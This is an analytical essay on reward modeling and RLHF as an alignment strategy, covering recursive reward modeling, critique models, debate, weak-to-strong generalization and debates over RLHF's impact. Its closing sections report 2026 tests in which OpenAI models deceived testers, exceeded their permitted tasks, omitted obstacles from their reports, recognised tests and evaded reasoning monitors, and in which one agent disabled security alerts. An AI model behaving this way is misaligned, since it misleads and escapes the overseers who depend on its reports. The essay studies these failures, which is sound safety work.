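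A fixed program cut each book into sections. A single model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At tenfold compression, 100,000 words would become 10,000, then 1,000, then 100. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and a reward model learned from the comparisons, as in earlier OpenAI work.

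Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of shorter summaries, so labelers could supervise the summary of a book they hadn't read. If they had needed to read the book, each data point would have cost more than 50 times as much.

The researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, paid two people to read each one, and had them rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that some human-written summaries also got. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events.

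Wu and colleagues reported that mistakes at lower levels compounded at each stage, and ratings for whole books were much lower than ratings for any of the separate summarising tasks. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model, which saw the passage without the rest of the chapter, summarised it as a marriage proposal. A labeler at the next level, seeing only the summaries, could not have noticed the mistake.

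The labeling rule that made the method affordable therefore also removed the chance to correct inherited errors. Splitting up the book caused other problems. A detail in a mystery may seem unimportant until the last chapter, and resentment that builds through many small remarks may never appear in a chapter summary.

Training at the higher levels helped less than the researchers had hoped. Models trained on only the first part of the tree, which consisted of 10 to 13 sections of the book and the summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. A single level of assisted judgement was enough to teach the skill, which is encouraging for this task but is not evidence that a longer chain helps.

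Wu and colleagues settled a question from the previous year's work on Reddit summaries, which was whether comparisons are more useful for training than an equal amount of careful human writing. They tested this with the smaller model on the opening sections of books. Training on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations, but 10,000 of each did significantly better than 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons also took a third as long to collect as demonstrations.

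The project counts as recursive reward modeling only if the lower-level summaries are seen as help for the judge. They were also parts of the task itself, which makes the project closer to imitation of expert reasoning. It also split the task in a simple, fixed way, by cutting the book into sections, and most tasks have no equivalent.

### Models that write critiques, 2022 and 2024

A year later, another OpenAI team directly tested whether models could help people judge answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used supervised fine-tuning on human examples to train models both to answer questions about a passage, such as a request to summarise a story's setting, and to write critiques of the answers.

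In the main experiment, people listed as many flaws in an answer as they could find. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques written by the model. The answers came from the model, people answering honestly, and people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's answers, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
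| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of people's criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Across all three kinds of answer, people found about 50% more flaws with help, and their criticisms were almost as likely to be valid as those made without help. Validity mattered because someone who sees eight confident critiques might simply accept them. The writers of the misleading answers checked which criticisms were valid. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and even with help people missed more than half of the planted ones. The researchers had picked longer passages to see a larger effect.

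Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though their answers were harder to fault. This is good news for recursion, which needs the helper to improve along with the model it helps to judge. But Saunders and colleagues also had a model write two answers and chose between them using either the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw or a person's judgment of how serious a flaw the model's critique exposed. The model's estimate picked better answers at every model size, and there was no clear sign that the gap was closing as models grew. So a model may be able to detect a bad answer without being able to explain to a person what is wrong with it.

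This work still differed from recursive reward modeling in two ways. The researchers didn't train the answering model on the assisted judgements. They also switched from asking people to compare answers with the model's help to asking them to list flaws, because comparison was harder to work with. Reward modeling depends on comparisons, so finding more flaws helps only if it also leads people to choose the better answer.

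OpenAI tried critiques again in 2024, this time for code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in review. The researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Reviewers preferred its critiques to those written by paid humans in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. This was stronger evidence that a model can find what a person misses, but as in 2022, the researchers evaluated the reviews and didn't train a new model on them.

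### Debate with weaker judges

Two groups tested debate in 2024 by making the judge weaker than the debaters. Akbir Khan and colleagues used questions about long stories that the judge couldn't read. Two stronger models that could read the story argued for different answers and quoted from it. Human judges got 88% of the questions right after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Judges that were language models got 76%, compared with 48%.

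Google DeepMind then tried a broader set of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer. Compared with judges who answered unaided, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on the other tasks. Hiding a text is a convenient way to give debaters an advantage, but it differs from an advantage in ability, because a debater can immediately share the missing information by quoting the text. Quoting a line of a proof doesn't give the same help to a judge who can't follow the proof. The DeepMind researchers also didn't train their models to debate, so the experiment didn't test the effect that Barnes was hoping for.

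Earlier experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, in which Barnes took part, had revealed another obstacle. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that neither side can find. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to point to a faulty step. In 2025, a group including Irving proposed a form of debate meant to defeat this tactic. Their proof depends on assumptions about how stable the argument is under small errors, which bears on the question of accumulation.

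### Weak teachers and strong students

OpenAI's experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, from 2023, took away the helper and asked what happens if the judge is simply worse than the student. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger pretrained model on those imperfect labels. They measured how much of the gap the student closed:

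gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 performed close to GPT-3.5 when the loss included a term that let it keep its own confident answers. It did not simply copy the weaker model's mistakes. If this held in general, it would repair the induction argument, because each agent would correct some of the errors in its training signal.

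However, on the task closest to this subject, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap. A small model's mistakes may also differ from a person's. A student may learn people's mistakes more easily, since pretraining has already taught it to imitate people. GPT-4 had also read a great deal of human writing in pretraining, including discussion of the tasks it was tested on, while future systems may have to do things no one has written about.

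### Why the chain stayed short

Of the experiments described here, only the book summary experiment trained a model on judgements made with a model's help. The simplest explanation for the slow progress is Christiano's, that models up to GPT-3 were too weak for debate and decomposition. In his 2023 post, he still called debate and recursive reward modeling plausible ways to align mildly superhuman systems.

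When models became capable enough, developers had less need for the method. People could rate a chatbot's answers without help, and programs could check mathematics and code. A company that can train a better model with a test suite has little reason to build a series of helper models that would mainly be useful for later systems.

In a 2025 theoretical study, Joshua Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, with chess-style Elo ratings for both. They worked out the best way to arrange a chain in which each overseen model becomes the next overseer. When the final system was rated 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated that the chain would succeed about half the time in debate and less than 15% of the time in three other games, which included finding hidden faults in code. Success rates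 fell further for stronger systems. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate from games between existing models, but they suggest that adding levels doesn't make up for a large gap in ability.

Organisational changes also interrupted the work. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike took over his team. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and set a goal of solving the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent systems within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get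 computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products. He continued the work at Anthropic. The team lasted less than one of its four planned years, so its end is little evidence about whether recursion can work.

### Is grading by models recursion in practice?

Arguably, developers already use models to help judge the next model, without calling it recursive reward modeling. DeepSeek-V3 chose the better answer in each pair used to train R1's helpfulness reward model, and other models grade answers against rubrics. People who once ranked answers now write criteria. This fits Leike and colleagues' prediction that people's contribution would become more abstract as models took over the details.

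The resemblance is weaker on the points meant to make recursion safe. In the 2018 procedure, the helper does a simpler job than the new agent, and a person makes the final judgement with its help. DeepSeek-V3 did the whole job of judging, and no person reviewed its verdicts before they determined R1's reward. The plan also had people hand over details only once they trusted the helper with them, whereas developers usually accept a grader because it agrees with people on average.

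DeepSeek filtered out the pairs on which V3's verdicts were inconsistent, but a bias that V3 shows every time would pass the filter and reach the next model. In terms of the arithmetic above, the filter catches some new errors but doesn't give later stages a way to repair old ones.

The missing argument hasn't mattered much for chatbots, because people still see the answers and complain about bad ones. They can't do that for work nobody can read, which is the work the plan was meant to help with. Before then, a developer could measure the danger using the planted flaws from 2022, by hiding a known error in a piece of work, giving it to a person with the current helper, and recording how often they find it. Repeating this with each new generation would show whether the chain is losing accuracy. The one published baseline for this test is 45%, on passages of a few thousand tokens, which leaves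 a lot of room for improvement.

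## Two measures of success: adoption and progress on superhuman systems

Reward modeling from human comparisons is now an ordinary part of chatbot training, but the plan to extend it by having each model help judge the next has hardly begun. Whether the bet succeeded depends on whether success means this adoption or progress on supervising work that people still can't judge.

### Four ways to measure success

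Besides adoption and progress on superhuman systems, two other measures can change the verdict:

- Adoption: how many of the AI systems in use have the method in their training.
- Counterfactual effect: the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the researchers had worked on something else. Nobody can observe the alternative, so any figure is a guess.
- Survival of the original parts: how many of the bet's five ideas (comparisons, a separate reward model, a sequential agent, recursion and scaling to superhuman systems) developers still use.
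- Progress on systems that people can't judge: how far the method has helped anyone align a system whose work its users couldn't check unaided.

A method can do well on one measure of success and badly on another. If another company would otherwise have developed RLHF a year later, just as many chatbots might use it today, and the original work would only have sped up its development by a year. DPO made training on comparisons cheaper by dropping the separate reward model, one of the original parts, and so helped adoption. The 2025 proof about debate from Irving's group is progress on supervising work that people can't judge, even if no developer ever uses it.

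### The case for "most successful"

Reward modeling was the most successful alignment bet made before language models if three claims are true:

1. Developers came to use it in products.
2. None of its rivals from 2017–2018 entered products to the same degree.
3. Use in products is the right test of an alignment method.

The claim about products is easy to support. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as the primary strategy for fine-tuning language models before release, and names GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as examples. The survey is about the method's faults, so its 32 authors had no reason to flatter it. One of them, David Krueger, had also helped write the 2018 plan.

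The claim about rivals needs more care. The alternatives that the 2018 plan listed have fared as follows:

| Approach | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Imitation learning | It entered products as supervised fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite several supervised methods with results competitive with RLHF |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Lambert and colleagues, in their history of RLHF, found little mention of it in RLHF research |
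| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | It offers a mathematical framework for analysing methods such as RLHF, according to Casper and colleagues |
| Myopic reinforcement learning | Chatbot training is myopic in effect, and *MONA* proposed a version for agents in 2025 |
| Imitating expert reasoning | OpenAI's book summaries of 2021 came close to it |
| Debate | It helped judges in experiments in 2024, most clearly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked |
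| Agent foundations | It plays no part in the published recipes for InstructGPT, Tülu 3 or DeepSeek-R1 |

Imitation learning is the main difficulty for the claim. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its customers were already trying models trained only on demonstrations, so imitation learning reached them before reward modeling did. The training recipes for Tülu 3 and R1 also still include imitation. Leike and colleagues had called it a strong alternative to reward modeling and a possible stepping stone, since agents trained by imitation might assist with other alignment research.

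A defender can reply that imitation was ordinary machine learning, which developers would have used whether or not anyone worried about alignment, and that people usually preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size. Both points are fair, but they narrow the claim to methods that researchers developed to align agents. Reward modeling is well ahead among those methods, though some of the credit belongs to myopic reinforcement learning, which chatbot training resembles.

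### How far the verdict relies on hindsight

How successful the bet looks depends partly on when it is judged. At the end of 2020, the best result on language was a model that summarised Reddit posts. By 2023, human comparisons were central to training leading chatbots, and by 2025 DeepSeek could train R1 with comparisons made by another model.

The competing approaches also had unequal chances. Lambert and colleagues attributed the neglect of inverse reinforcement learning mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable form of RLHF, and they wanted more investment in scaling that method to open-ended conversation. Leike and colleagues had given reasons to doubt inverse reinforcement learning, arguing that someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can ask for it far more easily than they can make it at eight for several days while an agent watches. That is a good argument about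 the effort demonstrations take, but it isn't an empirical comparison at InstructGPT's scale.

Luck also played a part, since nobody in 2018 knew how much pretraining would help the method. But one reason Leike and colleagues gave for choosing reward modeling was that it could benefit from advances in supervised learning and reinforcement learning. They deserve credit for picking a method that could be improved by progress made elsewhere, though not for foreseeing where that progress would come from.

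People who favoured reward modeling compiled the list of rivals, and they said it wasn't exhaustive. The table can't include any bet that nobody on either side wrote down in 2018.

### The 2018 plan's own standard

The claim that product use is the right test would have surprised the people who made the bet. Leike and colleagues set three requirements, and adoption bears directly on only one, that aligned agents should be economical to train, which InstructGPT met.

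They also required the method to be scalable, writing that any solution that fails to scale with its agents "can only serve as a stopgap". A chatbot whose answers people can read does not test whether the method scales.

Leike and colleagues' remaining requirement was pragmatism, which makes reward modeling easier to defend. They pointed out that physicists haven't unified gravity with the other forces but can still fly people to the moon. Similarly, a developer needs only to be confident that its new systems are more aligned than its current ones. By this more modest standard, RLHF did well with InstructGPT.

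A stopgap like RLHF can be worth having if it lasts until something better arrives, but its users need some idea of where it will fail. Casper and colleagues give the most detailed account of those failures. They call a problem tractable if improvements within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if solving it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. For example, they count labelers' careless mistakes as tractable because developers can clearly reduce them, though never to zero.

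Their survey sorts 23 problems this way:

| Stage of RLHF | Tractable | Fundamental | Example of a fundamental problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting human feedback | 6 | 4 | People can't judge performance on difficult tasks well |
| Training the reward model | 1 | 4 | Training hard against an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking |
| Training the policy | 4 | 2 | A policy can fail in new situations even if every reward in training was correct |
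| Training both together | 2 | 0 | None |

Casper and colleagues classed only one of the five problems with the reward model, the difficulty of evaluating it, as tractable. So they saw the least room for repair in the component at the centre of the 2018 plan.

Some of the ten fundamental problems don't count against the bet. One is that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society, but the 2018 plan dealt with one user and set that question aside. Another is that a limited budget forces a choice between more labels and better ones, as it does for any method that relies on people.

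Two other problems bear directly on superhuman systems. People judge hard tasks badly even when they have full information and plenty of time, and a system can mislead its judges. Comparisons can make this worse, because good work that is hard to recognise can lose most of them. In one of the survey's examples, a judge always sees that actions of type A are worth 1. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the judge recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks they are worth nothing. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the judge rated the actions instead, B would average 4 and A would average 1.

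The 2018 plan's answer to both problems was recursion. Casper and colleagues listed it among the ways to improve human feedback, but argued that feedback from AI can't be a complete solution, because someone first has to ensure that the AI giving the feedback is aligned. The plan avoids this problem at the start by using a helper whose work people can judge directly, but the chains of helpers built so far are too short to show whether alignment carries over from the first helper to its successors.

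Casper and colleagues recommended treating RLHF as one of several safety measures whose weaknesses don't overlap. They conceded that such measures may be hard to find, since many of RLHF's problems are common to machine learning in general. They also advised special caution because RLHF trains for approval, so its failures will tend to be ones that people struggle to notice.

None of this establishes when the method will stop working. Christiano, writing in the same year, thought that almost all the arguments against the approach apply only to systems beyond human level, and that it isn't clear how far beyond. He also thought the existing arguments made it plausible that a model would behave well in training so that it could act differently later, which is called deceptive alignment, but couldn't justify 90% confidence in this over 50%. The method could therefore have limits that are "fundamental"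 in the survey's sense and still serve as a stopgap through systems somewhat more capable than people.

### Did work on RLHF help safety?

Christiano argued that people can't get far with the hardest alignment problems until they have implemented basic solutions such as RLHF, which he never presented as an answer to those problems. Few researchers will listen to a worry about what RLHF can't fix if nobody has built it, particularly when models still misbehave in more mundane ways. Building it also lets researchers test their guesses about how it fails. He also argued that much of the earlier alignment work dealt with parts of the problem that RLHF solves anyway, and was needed only if RLHF took too much human feedback to be practical.

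Christiano also valued the engineering experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano thought some of those plans were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that most implementation problems can be solved by working in small steps and testing.

But he rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. Research had to address an important failure to count. His examples included:

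- getting correct answers where people can't easily judge them and no other feedback exists;
- preventing failures that are rare or that developers can't practise on;
- fixing cases where a model seems to know something and doesn't tell its users;
- producing small, controlled examples of the failures that would be most dangerous in powerful systems.

Cheaper labels or more pleasant chatbot answers don't by themselves count as progress on superhuman systems. This is a stricter test than adoption, and much of the work on comparisons since 2022 probably wouldn't pass it. Wen and colleagues' attempt to show RLHF teaching a model to mislead hurried judges would pass, whatever the flaws in its training code.

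Some people in the safety community thought the work had done harm. They argued that RLHF makes AI more useful and therefore more profitable, which brings dangerous capabilities sooner. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

Christiano first called the figure unreasonable. It turned out that Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, so that $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. What remained was how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result:

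| Cause | Whose estimate | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | Perhaps a few days |
| OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano called his own figure a wild guess. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's estimate, its share is four to eight weeks. Christiano would assign RLHF far less, so the two disagree more about RLHF than about ChatGPT.

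Christiano also thought companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later, and that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done it or something equally good. He doubted that holding back useful methods would make AI safer. He thought people would underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change, and he expected most useful safety research to happen when systems are close to being dangerous. He compared holding back methods to lobbying against a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against new ones.

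Habryka doubted that RLHF was inevitable. He said that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same staff. DeepMind did train a dialogue agent with human judgements in 2022, but Irving, who had led the first language work at OpenAI, worked on it, so it doesn't show that RLHF would have appeared without the original group.

He also pointed out that some defences of the work were inconsistent. People had told him that their RLHF research mattered because it might not otherwise happen, so they couldn't also excuse its commercial effects by saying that somebody else would have done it. This seems right, and the same reasoning applies to the benefits. If RLHF was coming anyway, having it early helped only through what safety researchers did with the extra time.

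Christiano nearly conceded this. The argument he found most compelling against the impact of his work was that the methods meant to follow RLHF, such as debate, didn't work well on GPT-3. On this view, researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work better with small models. His post gives a number for the speed-up but not for the benefit, so readers can't calculate the net effect.

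### What OpenAI's 2026 tests add

More recent evidence bears on the pragmatic standard that new systems should be more aligned than current ones. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

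The model was more capable in other respects. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes an improvement in "model laziness", the habit of stopping before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the same trade-off. All three accounts rely on one *Wall Street Journal* report, so they don't confirm one another.

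This fails the pragmatic standard, though OpenAI caught it before release. It is weaker evidence about human comparisons. OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression, so there is no basis yet for blaming a particular kind of reward. A reward for finishing tasks could teach a model to ignore limits, and that reward might come from a test rather than a person.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's safety report, which describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations. However, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Thezvi argues that similar scores amount to falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the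 challenge to grow.

Tests can still be useful when models recognise them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores helped to compare models.

The omitted obstacles matter more for reward modeling. A person who judges an agent's work by its outcome often relies on the agent's own report. If one report of a half-finished job admits a problem and another report of the same job leaves it out, a judge who doesn't investigate may well prefer the second. Collecting more comparisons from that judge would reinforce the omission. The remedy proposed in 2018 is a helper that checks the report against what happened, so solving the problem again depends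 on recursion.

OpenAI has also questioned the step that recursion depends on. According to a Japanese summary of the company's post, HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, OpenAI thinks the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for the next, more capable one. The summary also describes an agent that was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. Assumption 1 requires learning what the user intends, and the agent had not done so, whatever the cause.

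In September the company had gone further. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. That judgement covers all the industry's safety methods, and RLHF is only one of them. It is still notable coming from the company that did most to bring RLHF into products, and it is close to what Leike and colleagues meant by a stopgap.

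Tests of finished models can't show which part of training produced a fault, but outside researchers may soon be able to investigate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four organisations access to its internal models and some of its training data. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment evaluations after training.

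thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will test four claims. He welcomes the project but thinks it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The claim most relevant to reward modeling is that training did not incentivize subversion, because checking it requires examining what the rewards encouraged as well as how the finished model behaves.
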